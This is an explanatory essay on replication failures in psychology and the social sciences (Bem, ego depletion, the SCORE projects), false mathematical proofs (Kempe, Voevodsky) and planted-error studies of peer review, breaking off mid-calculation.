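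In Bem's first experiment, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. A computer chose the picture's position only after each guess. Students located erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, but did no better than chance with other pictures. In another experiment, students recalled words from a list and then practised a random selection of them. They had apparently recalled more of the words they were about to practise. Bem tested more than 1,000 people across nine experiments and reported an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results.

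The editor who handled the paper, Charles Judd, told *The New York Times* that four referees had found that it met the journal's standards, although nobody could suggest a mechanism. The referees were probably right about the standards. If precognition does not exist and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, at least eight of nine tests would come out positive by chance about once in three billion attempts. Anyone who took the statistics at face value would have had to accept precognition.

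The calculation changes completely if the tests were flexible. With a false-positive rate of 61%, the chance of at least eight successes in nine is

9 × 0.61⁸ × 0.39 + 0.61⁹ ≈ 0.08,

or 8%. Nobody has shown that Bem used all four of the freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated. But Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued in a reply in the same issue that he had explored his data and then presented the results as if he had predicted them. They noted that in a guide to writing journal articles, Bem had advised researchers to examine their data from every angle, including by analysing men and women separately and combining measures in new ways. Gelman and Loken added that a high hit rate for some other kind of picture could also have counted as evidence for precognition. Bem and two statisticians disputed the critics' analysis, and he stood by his results.

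Three British psychologists, Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French, each repeated Bem's word experiment with 50 people and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem did not publish replications, so it would not consider their paper. But the following year it published *Correcting the Past* (2012), in which Jeff Galak, Robyn LeBoeuf, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons reported seven experiments with 3,289 participants. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

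Bem and three colleagues then pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a small positive effect of 0.09. Pooling reduces random error, but if researchers analysed the original studies selectively, the average will have the same bias. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues therefore asked believers and sceptics to agree on a design beforehand and repeated the curtain experiment in ten laboratories with more than 2,000 people. In 2023 they reported that participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

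Nelson and colleagues put Bem's article on precognition first in their list of the events of 2010 to 2012 that made psychologists examine their methods. Most psychologists easily rejected precognition, but they had more difficulty with the fact that Bem had used roughly the same methods that supported many findings they believed.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is one finding that failed to replicate. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so resisting one temptation leaves a person with less willpower for the next task. They brought hungry students into a room that smelled of fresh biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. Those students gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for students who could eat the sweets and 21 for students who had no food.

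The idea matched everyday experience, and researchers soon reported similar effects with many other tasks. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. With so many tests behind it, readers had good reason to consider the effect well established.

In 2014 Evan Carter and Michael McCullough found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from that collection. After correcting for the gap, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Such corrections depend on assumptions about the missing studies, so other researchers organised new experiments whose results would be reported whatever they were.

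In the first, published in 2016, Hagger and colleagues coordinated 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs gave a plausible reason for the failure, objecting that the computer task had not properly taxed self-control. In the original version, participants first learned a habit and then had to resist it, but the new version left out the first step.

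Vohs then led a larger test, published in 2021, with procedures that supporters of the theory considered suitable. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers included participants whom their plan had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant. The same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues reported a significant effect of 0.10 from 12 laboratories.

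A small effect may therefore exist, but it is probably about a tenth to a sixth of the size the earlier literature suggested. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups. The radish experiment had 67 people in all. The early studies were far too small to detect such an effect reliably, so most of their large positive results must have come from chance and selection, unless the original tasks worked in some way that the later ones did not.

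### The SCORE replications

Individual cases cannot show how common the problem is. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to replicate 100 studies from three psychology journals (presented for students in Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*). The replications matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026).

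A much larger project, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), covered economics, education, political science, sociology and business as well as psychology. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it in the hope of getting an automatic credibility rating for research. *Nature* published three main papers from it in April 2026.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The project drew a random sample of 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 and made 1,500 of them eligible. Research teams then chose studies they had the skills and money to repeat, so the final selection was not random. Some teams ran new experiments, while others tested the claim on existing data that the original authors had not used. Referees approved each plan in advance,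 and the reviewers included at least one original author if any agreed to take part.

Replications produced a significant result matching the original pattern for 49.3% of the papers, no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 9.7%. A paper with several claims could count as a partial success. When Tyner and colleagues counted each claim separately, 55.1% replicated successfully.

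The effects were also much smaller in the replications. Where possible, the researchers converted results to a correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a typical finding went from explaining about 6% of the differences between people to 1%. The replication effect was smaller than the original for 80% of the papers with comparable figures.

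Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the results do not support the idea that psychology has an unusual problem.

Fewer than half the original claims may have been false, because the replications could miss small effects. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. But a study of 545 people, the median size of the replications, would detect a real correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

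If true effects were as large as the original papers reported, a 49.3% replication rate would mean that about 48% of the claims were true. If true effects were typically 0.10, about 75% would have to be true. Both estimates assume that false claims replicate 2.5% of the time, because half of all false positives point in the original direction. They also treat every study as typical, which is a big simplification. Still, they show that the same replication rate could occur because many claims were wrong, or because many were right about the direction of an effect but badly wrong about its size.

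### Why the success rate depends on the question

Tyner and colleagues measured replication success by 13 criteria, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median was 49.3%, the same as the rate based on statistical significance.

The highest figure came from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the pooled result was significant. This test is generous because every original study was positive, and a positive result that arose by chance still counts toward the pooled result.

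The lowest figure comes from counting a replication as successful only if its confidence interval contained the original effect. By this test, a replication could clearly confirm that an effect existed and still fail because the effect was smaller or larger than the original. A government choosing a school programme might care about the size of the effect, since that determines whether the programme is worth its cost, while someone testing a theory may need to know only whether the effect is in the predicted direction.

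The researchers' own judgements of success matched the results of the significance test almost perfectly. Tyner and colleagues noted that other judges might have chosen differently, and they did not declare any of the 13 criteria the best.

### Changed settings and selected results

A replication may fail because the world has changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American politics that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A researcher repeating it a decade later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. Each choice depends on an assumption about why the original effect occurred, and that assumption could be wrong.

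The SCORE teams tried to reduce this problem by using original materials where they could and inviting original authors to criticise the design, but they do not claim to have removed it. Something besides chance was probably at work, since 9.7% of papers had significant results in the opposite direction, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected if the original effects had been zero. Differences between populations, or faults in either the original study or the replication, could explain some of these reversals.

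Differences in setting are a less convincing explanation for most failed replications. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological findings with more than 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories. Results usually varied little from place to place, and findings that failed tended to fail everywhere. If an effect does depend on the setting, the original claim that it was general was still wrong.

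Another objection is that SCORE repeated only positive findings. Some of these will have been overestimates by chance, so a second measurement should on average be smaller even if nobody has done anything wrong, an effect called regression to the mean. Tyner and colleagues accept this and tried to measure it. In a sample of 200 papers, they collected all the results that fitted their selection process, significant or not. They found that 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6%) were significant, so their rule of repeating only positive findings had excluded only about one result in ten.

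But that figure also suggests heavy selection before publication. Even if researchers tested only true hypotheses, their studies would need about 90% power to succeed so often. Selection by authors and journals may well explain much of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10. The original researchers were therefore not necessarily incompetent, but readers who relied on their published numbers were still misled.

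Tyner and colleagues warn, as the National Academies did, against reading too much into a single replication, whether it succeeds or fails. They write that the problem to solve is "overconfidence" rather than unreplicability itself. A field that explores unlikely ideas should expect many failed replications. Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, told The New York Times that the results were very convincing and consistent with earlier, smaller studies.

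### The same data, analysed again

A replication needs new data. The other two SCORE papers examined whether published results hold up on the original data, which should be an easier test.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat published analyses exactly. They had authors' data for 144 of 600 papers and rebuilt the datasets for another 38 from original sources such as public records. Of the 143 papers they tested, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% reproduced at least approximately, with effects within 15% of the published values and p-values within 0.05.

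According to the Center for Open Science, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when authors had provided both data and code. When the researchers had to rebuild the data themselves, only 38% did. A failure in the second group may mean that the original authors made a mistake or described their steps too vaguely to follow. Authors who share their files may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. In an accepted version of the paper, Miske and colleagues report that data were available for 54% of papers in political science but only about 3% in education.

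Abel Brodeur, an economist who runs the Institute for Replication, told The New York Times that researchers make mistakes when they format data or write programs, and called some coding errors "crazy". A referee who has only the manuscript can't see such errors.

The third paper, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), examined analytic flexibility directly. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts separately tested one claim using the original data. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. Each analyst chose whatever method seemed best and reported one main result, so nobody was trying different analyses to get a significant result.

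The effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of the reanalyses with comparable figures, and within 0.20 in 57%. The analysts reached the original conclusion more often, in 74% of the reanalyses. They found no effect or could not decide in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. But they unanimously supported the original claim for only 34 of the 100 studies.

The analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference, but the design of the original study seemed to matter. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers measure people without assigning them to treatments. An experimenter fixes many choices before collecting data, whereas someone analyzing an existing survey must decide which variables to use and what to adjust for.

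These figures could be too pessimistic, because some analysts may have made mistakes or wanted to find something new. But they could also be too optimistic. All the analysts had seen the original paper, which could have drawn them towards its method, and the project probably left out some of the weakest work by excluding studies whose results had failed an attempt at exact reproduction.

The reanalyses tended to give smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original studies. We would expect this if the original researchers had leaned towards analyses that favoured their claims, but Aczel and colleagues point out that the new analysts may have leaned the other way.

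Preregistration would help with the first kind of bias, because researchers could no longer choose an analysis after seeing the results. Aczel and colleagues expect it to do little about disagreement among honest analysts. A plan written in advance commits a researcher to one reasonable analysis, but another might give a different answer. They recommend having several analysts work on important claims, or having one team run many defensible analyses and report them all. Recruiting hundreds of people for this is slow, which is one reason for the interest in AI analysts, discussed later. Aczel and colleagues think readers should put less confidence in a single analysis, but they don't think their results are a reason to reject past research.

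### A retracted paper on high replicability

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by John Protzko, Jon Krosnick and colleagues, reported more encouraging results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Four laboratories contributed four new findings each, and each laboratory then tried to replicate all sixteen. The replications were significant in the expected direction 86% of the time, and their effects were on average 97% as large as the originals. Protzko, Krosnick and their colleagues credited large samples, preregistration and open methods.

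Berna Devezer, a marketing professor who studies research methods, and Joseph Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, found that the paper's main analysis had not been preregistered, although the research team had stated that it was. The team had originally planned to study whether effects shrink as researchers keep repeating an experiment. It found no such decline, and the published paper focused mainly on the high replication rate instead. Devezer and Bak-Coleman also argued that the design could not show what had caused the high rate, because it had no comparison group of studies done without the recommended practices.

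The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the false statements about preregistration, incomplete reporting, and the use of measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. The researchers agreed that the statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the other concerns. The retraction did not show that the sixteen findings were false or that anyone had invented data.

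Several of the authors knew a great deal about selective analysis. Leif Nelson had co-written *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek was one of the leaders of SCORE. Krosnick, a psychologist, had stopped doubting LaCour's study when he saw Green's name on it. Devezer and Bak-Coleman could check the claim about preregistration because the team had put its planning documents online.

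## False proofs that mathematicians accepted

The whole argument of a mathematical proof is on the page, so a reader with enough training and time can check every step without visiting a laboratory or contacting a survey firm. Mathematicians have still accepted false proofs, sometimes for many years, because checking every step is slow and few readers do it.

### Kempe's proof that four colours are enough

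While colouring a map of the English counties in 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours always seemed enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Regions count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a corner. *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026) recounts that the question reached the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who could neither prove that four colours were always enough nor find a map that needed five.

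Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. Crilly's *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* (2005) reports that Arthur Cayley, Kempe's former teacher and one of Britain's leading mathematicians, had encouraged him. The historian Robin Wilson adds that Cayley's friend J. J. Sylvester commissioned the paper for the new *American Journal of Mathematics*. At least one mathematician, William Story, read it closely before it appeared, and MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* reports that he made some simplifications.

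Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest regions. He first showed that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. This follows from Euler's formula, which implies that a map with n regions has at most 3n − 6 pairs of neighbours. If every region had six or more neighbours, there would be at least 6n/2 = 3n pairs, which is too many.

Kempe's argument uses a region, X, with at most five neighbours. The rest of the map has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it, and Kempe only had to find a colour for X. If X has three neighbours or fewer, at least one colour is left for it. If X has four or five, its neighbours may use all four colours, and Kempe then had to recolour part of the map to free one.

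He did this with what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A red-green chain consists of a red region and every red or green region you can reach from it by passing only through red and green regions. Any other region bordering the chain must be blue or yellow, since a red or green one would belong to the chain. So Kempe could swap red and green throughout the chain without giving any two neighbours the same colour.

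Kempe's proof is correct for the case where X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. If the red neighbour's red-green chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping the colours in that chain turns the red neighbour green, and X can be red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it forms a closed loop with X that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A blue-yellow chain can't cross that loop, so swapping the colours in the blue neighbour's chain turns that neighbour yellow and frees blue for X.

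### Two valid swaps that interfere

If X has five neighbours, one colour may appear twice. Suppose the neighbours, in order around X, are A (blue), B (red), C (blue), D (green) and E (yellow). If B's red-green chain does not reach D, or its red-yellow chain does not reach E, swapping the colours in that chain frees red, as before. The difficult case is when the chains reach both D and E.

Kempe then used two swaps. The red-green chain from B to D cuts C off from E, so he could swap blue and yellow in C's chain without changing E. The red-yellow chain from B to E cuts A off from D, so he could swap blue and green in A's chain without changing D. Together, the swaps would make A green and C yellow, leaving blue for X.

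Either swap is valid alone. But the two chains that act as barriers both contain red regions, so they can cross at a red region. The areas that Kempe recolours can then touch.

A map of nine regions is enough to show the problem. Region X is in the middle, surrounded by a ring of five regions, A to E. A and C are blue, B is red, D is green and E is yellow. Outside B are a green region P, which touches A and B, and a yellow region Q, which touches B, C and P. A red region S surrounds the whole map and touches every region except B and X. This is the difficult case because a red-green chain connects B to D through P and S, and a red-yellow chain connects B to E through Q and S. A's blue-green chain contains only A and P, and C's blue-yellow chain contains only C and Q.

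| Region | Original colour | After A's swap only | After C's swap only | After both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue | green | blue | green |
| B | red | red | red | red |
| C | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
| D | green | green | green | green |
| E | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| P | green | **blue** | green | **blue** |
| Q | yellow | yellow | **blue** | **blue** |
| S | red | red | red | red |

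After both swaps, the neighbours P and Q are both blue. On this map, Kempe could have avoided this by working out C's chain again after the first swap. That doesn't work in general, because the first swap turns P blue and breaks the red-green barrier that kept C's chain from reaching E. On a slightly larger map, C's new chain can run through P to E, and the second swap then turns E blue.

### What Heawood kept

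In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem appeared, Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map too, so it showed that the proof was flawed but didn't disprove the theorem.

Heawood proved in the same paper that five colours are enough for any map, according to MacTutor's *Percy John Heawood*. Kempe's method works with five colours because it no longer needs a second swap. If five neighbours use all five colours, each colour appears only once, so the argument for four neighbours frees a colour with one swap.

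Kempe's general plan also survived. Theorem of the Day, a website that explains well-known theorems, says his flawed proof contained the essence of the eventual one. The plan was to list arrangements of regions so that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them, then show that no smallest counterexample can contain any. Kempe listed only single regions with up to five neighbours, and his argument failed for a region with exactly five. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof of this kind with a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements. They used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check the list, and Kempe chains were still their main tool.

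Kempe's readers knew enough mathematics to find his mistake, but they had little to warn them of it. The four-colour theorem is true, so nobody could find a map that needed five colours, and a mathematician who relied on the result would never have run into a contradiction. The only way to discover the error was to read the five-neighbour case and check whether the second colour swap was still safe after the first.

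### The mistake in Voevodsky's work on motivic cohomology

In 2002, Vladimir Voevodsky received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, partly for his work on motivic cohomology (Grayson 2018, *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*). Motivic cohomology attaches algebraic quantities to shapes defined by polynomial equations. When he received the medal, Voevodsky already knew that one of the papers behind this work contained a mistake.

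In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture in Princeton, Voevodsky (2014) described an earlier case of a flawed proof. Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper in 1986, but Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), which left most of the paper's claims without a proof. A new argument, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph of the original with thirty pages, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it as correct.

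Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied that paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky gave lectures on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

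### A counterexample without a known mistake

The other error was in a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1991. They were working on Alexander Grothendieck's idea for describing a space algebraically. One lists the space's points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. The resulting system is called an ∞-groupoid. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly, while in a weak one they only need to hold up to a further deformation.

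Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to prove that strict systems, which are much easier to handle than weak ones, could describe every space if one ignores stretching and bending. Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic (2025) point out in *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* that if they had been right, there would have been little reason to study weak systems.

In 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that no strict system can describe even an ordinary sphere. The central difficulty takes only a few lines. Deformations can be combined in two ways, written here as ∘ and ·, and in a strict system the two obey an exact rule:

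(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d).

Let a and b be deformations that begin and end with the path that stays at one point, and let e be the deformation that does nothing. Then

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b,

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a.

So a · b equals b · a exactly in a strict system. On an actual sphere, changing the order requires a further deformation, which carries information about the sphere. The strict system replaces that deformation with an equality and loses the information.

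Simpson noted that specialists already knew of this phenomenon. But one earlier version of the objection assumed that every deformation had an exact inverse, and Kapranov and Voevodsky could reply that theirs did not. Simpson extended the argument to any method for turning strict systems into spaces, provided the method met a few basic conditions, as theirs was supposed to.

Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right. They had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. He later called the situation "outrageous" and gave two reasons for it. Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so the mistake might have been in his counterexample, and both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations by 1998. Other researchers doubted the result enough to stop using it, but nobody came forward to challenge the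 two men. Joachim Kock's *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* describes Simpson as having concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error.

An outsider had reason to trust Simpson's paper more than Kapranov and Voevodsky's, because Simpson had written out his argument in detail and built it on a well-understood obstacle. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), Hadzihasanovic blames the difficulty of finding the mistake partly on how few details Kapranov and Voevodsky had given. Others had suspected the proof of their Lemma 3.4, but he was the first to identify the faulty sentence with confidence, 29 years after the paper's publication. In that sentence, which begins "Therefore there exists a sequence", they had asserted that a series of simple moves could always turn one diagram into another. He gave an example where no such series exists.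 Simon Henry had already argued, in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), that the pair underestimated how complicated these diagrams can be.

### Why readers skip the hard steps

Voevodsky thought his motivic mistake had survived because of how mathematicians check proofs. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct. He was explaining his own experience, but the explanation also fits Kempe's proof well. The five-neighbour case uses the same chains and the same reasoning about loops as the four-neighbour case. A reader who has followed the first argument therefore has good reason to expect the second to work, and each of its swaps is valid on its own.

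An error can go unnoticed when every reader skips the same familiar-looking step. Skipping such steps is usually sensible, because most of them are correct. If ten seminar groups each check a random tenth of a paper's steps, there is about a 65% chance that at least one group examines a particular faulty step. But if all ten concentrate on the new ideas and skip the routine-looking lemma that contains the error, the chance is close to zero. This may be why years of seminars missed the error that Voevodsky found when Deligne was checking every step.

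Length also matters, though less in Kempe's case, since a reader could have worked through his argument in an afternoon. Voevodsky worried more about the mathematics he wanted to do next. Writing it out rigorously would take an enormous effort and produce a text that was very hard to read, and he asked who would make sure he had not made a mistake. In Scientific American's *Voevodsky’s Mathematical Revolution*, he said that collaboration also requires enormous trust, because carefully checking a partner's work is too much labour.

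### What formal verification settles

His answer was formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument in a precise language such as Lean or Coq. The program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The mathematician's reputation doesn't affect the check, and the hundredth routine step is checked as strictly as the first.

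A proof-checking program would have rejected Kempe's proof, because he would have had to prove that no two neighbours shared a colour after both swaps, which is false. Kapranov and Voevodsky would have had to construct the sequence of moves whose existence they asserted. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a complete proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, one such program. According to Rutherford, a sceptic now has to trust only the small core of the program that applies the rules.

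Formal verification does not settle whether the theorem in the computer is the theorem people care about. Voevodsky divided a foundation for mathematics into three parts. The computer handles only the first, which is a formal language with rules it can check. The other two are a way for people to attach meaning to the language's sentences and a way to encode mathematical ideas in it.

Someone formalising the four-colour theorem could mistakenly define "neighbour" so that no two regions ever qualify. One colour would then be enough for every map, and the proof-checking program would correctly accept a very short proof that four are enough. If the definition instead counted regions that meet only at a corner, the theorem would be false, because ten slices of a pie all meet in the centre and would need ten colours. A person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean therefore has to check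 the definitions.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim is usually far less work than reading the proof. This is the main attraction of formal verification, especially now that AI systems also write proofs. For the four-colour theorem, the reader has to understand maps, borders and colours. For a claim about ∞-groupoids, the definitions are difficult, and specialists could still disagree about whether a formal version captures the idea.

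Translating a proof for a computer to check can also take a lot of work. Around 2000 Voevodsky found no program suited to his kind of mathematics, and he spent years developing new foundations, partly to make one practical. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant himself and no longer worried about mistakes in his arguments. But in the lecture text printed by the Institute for Advanced Study, he added that most mathematicians still did not think computer checking was a good idea.

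The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof step by step, which nobody could do with the computer calculations in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. As Rutherford notes in reply, the parts that people checked by hand contained more errors than the parts the machine checked, though all of those errors were repairable.

### Whether mistakes can be repaired

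Errors in published proofs may be less worrying than they seem, because mathematicians often find a gap in a proof, fill it, and keep the theorem. If most mistakes are like this, a community that accepts a flawed proof has still usually accepted a true statement.

In Voevodsky's motivic work, a weaker lemma did everything that the false one had done. Bloch's lemma also turned out to be provable, but thirty pages of new argument had to replace a single paragraph, which is more than the word "repair" suggests. The four-colour theorem, which Kempe claimed to have proved, was true as well, but mathematicians needed another 86 years to prove it after Heawood's paper exposed the error, and Heawood himself worked on the problem for 60 years. It would be misleading to describe Kempe's proof as nearly right just because the theorem was eventually proved.

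Kapranov and Voevodsky's main result was false, so their proof could not be repaired. Some of the work was sound, though, and Hadzihasanovic proved a version of the first half of their argument. Simpson suggested that a system might work if all its rules were strict except those about doing nothing, and Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic have since proved a result in that spirit. In other cases, nobody knows whether the result is true. Mathematicians believed for several years that Mark Spivakovsky had proved a major conjecture about removing the sharp points from geometric shapes, until someone found a mistake. The conjecture was still open when Voevodsky gave his lecture.

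These cases are famous, so they can't show what share of mistakes are harmless. They are probably worse than the undiscovered mistakes, which are more likely to be in proofs of true theorems. A mathematician can expose a false theorem by finding a counterexample, as Simpson did, without locating the faulty step, but a bad proof of a true theorem is discovered only if someone reads the faulty step carefully.

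This is some reassurance to a mathematician who relies on a large literature, but much less to one who relies on a particular theorem whose proof has just failed. Voevodsky could not have known that his applications would still hold before he found the weaker lemma. He was equally confident about his paper with Kapranov, which turned out to be wrong.

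## What reviewers catch when errors are planted in papers

In a planted-error test, researchers insert known errors into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many of the errors they report. This measures how good reviewers are at finding mistakes, which the cases so far can't do because nobody knows how many mistakes there were to find. Editors at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran the classic tests in the 1990s and early 2000s, and in 2026 researchers ran similar ones on AI systems.

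### The BMJ experiments

Fiona Godlee, an editor at the *BMJ*, and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) reports that they got 221 reports back and that reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

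Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice more faults if they could not see the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither change helped, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 faults. Reviewers who could not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 would mean no difference. In the finance experiment described earlier, a Nobel laureate's name made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection, whereas here seeing the names apparently made them more likely to. If the effect is real, names can change what reviewers recommend without changing how many faults they notice.

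Sara Schroter, a researcher at the *BMJ*, then led a larger trial to find out whether training would help. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues chose three published randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work, a subject doctors in any specialty could follow, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They randomly assigned the roughly 600 reviewers who agreed to take part to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They asked everyone to review the first paper before any training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

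In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that the 607 reviewers caught an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of the three papers. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that reviewers did no better on the minor errors, finding about one in five.

Training made a small difference that did not last. On the second paper, reviewers who had used the self-taught package found 3.14 major errors on average and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the gap was no longer significant after adjusting for each reviewer's initial performance. Four-fifths of workshop attendees had expected their reviews to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* later pooled four trials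 of training, mentoring or feedback involving 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied considerably between trials.

### Which errors reviewers noticed

In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to groups that could have made the groups unequal from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out. Randomisation is one of the first things people learn to check in a trial, and a reader can find the error in one paragraph of the methods.

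Reviewers did badly at catching errors about the context of a study, and Schroter and colleagues single these out as the kind editors should not expect reviewers to find. A reviewer probably needs to know something that isn't in the manuscript to spot one.

But reviewers also miss errors they could catch without outside knowledge, just by comparing two parts of the same paper. In another test with an invented manuscript, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

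Reviewers may be less likely to notice a paper's errors when they like its result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version. They were also more likely to recommend the positive version and rated its methods higher. This is better evidence than the hoaxes could supply, because the experimenters changed only the conclusion.

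### Rejecting a paper without finding most of its errors

Many of the *BMJ* reviewers still correctly recommended rejection, because the papers were so bad. For the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended it, as did 84% of those who had attended the workshop and 92% of those who had used the self-taught package. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject a paper.

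At least one reviewer in the earlier experiment did not try to list every error. The reviewer wrote to Times Higher Education that the paper had contained "a number of fatal flaws", and that the review had listed three and offered a closer look if the editors wanted a fuller list. A count of three out of eight makes this reviewer look careless, even though the advice to the editor was right.

The objection is a good one, and the averages do understate what reviewers could find if someone paid them to find everything. But it can't explain the whole result, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early and still found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in any of the three papers.

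Readers may also run out of attention after finding two or three problems, however many there are. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. They found about two each, nearly the same number that Godlee's reviewers found out of eight. The tasks were different, so the match could be a coincidence.

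An editor deciding whether to print a very bad paper needs reviewers to find only one fatal flaw. If the editor follows the majority of three untrained reviewers, each with a 76% chance of recommending rejection, the paper will not be rejected about 15% of the time, which is low but not negligible for a paper with nine major errors. A rejected author can also fix the three faults the reviewers listed and send the paper elsewhere with the other six intact.

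The false work that experts accepted for years was usually harder to catch than a paper with several planted errors. Kempe's proof had only one bad step, so a reader who missed it had no other errors to find.

### How much a second and third reviewer add

Journals rely on more than one referee partly in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. At 2.58 errors out of nine, a single reviewer finds any given error about 29% of the time. If three reviewers worked independently and every error were equally easy to see, the share that at least one of them found would be

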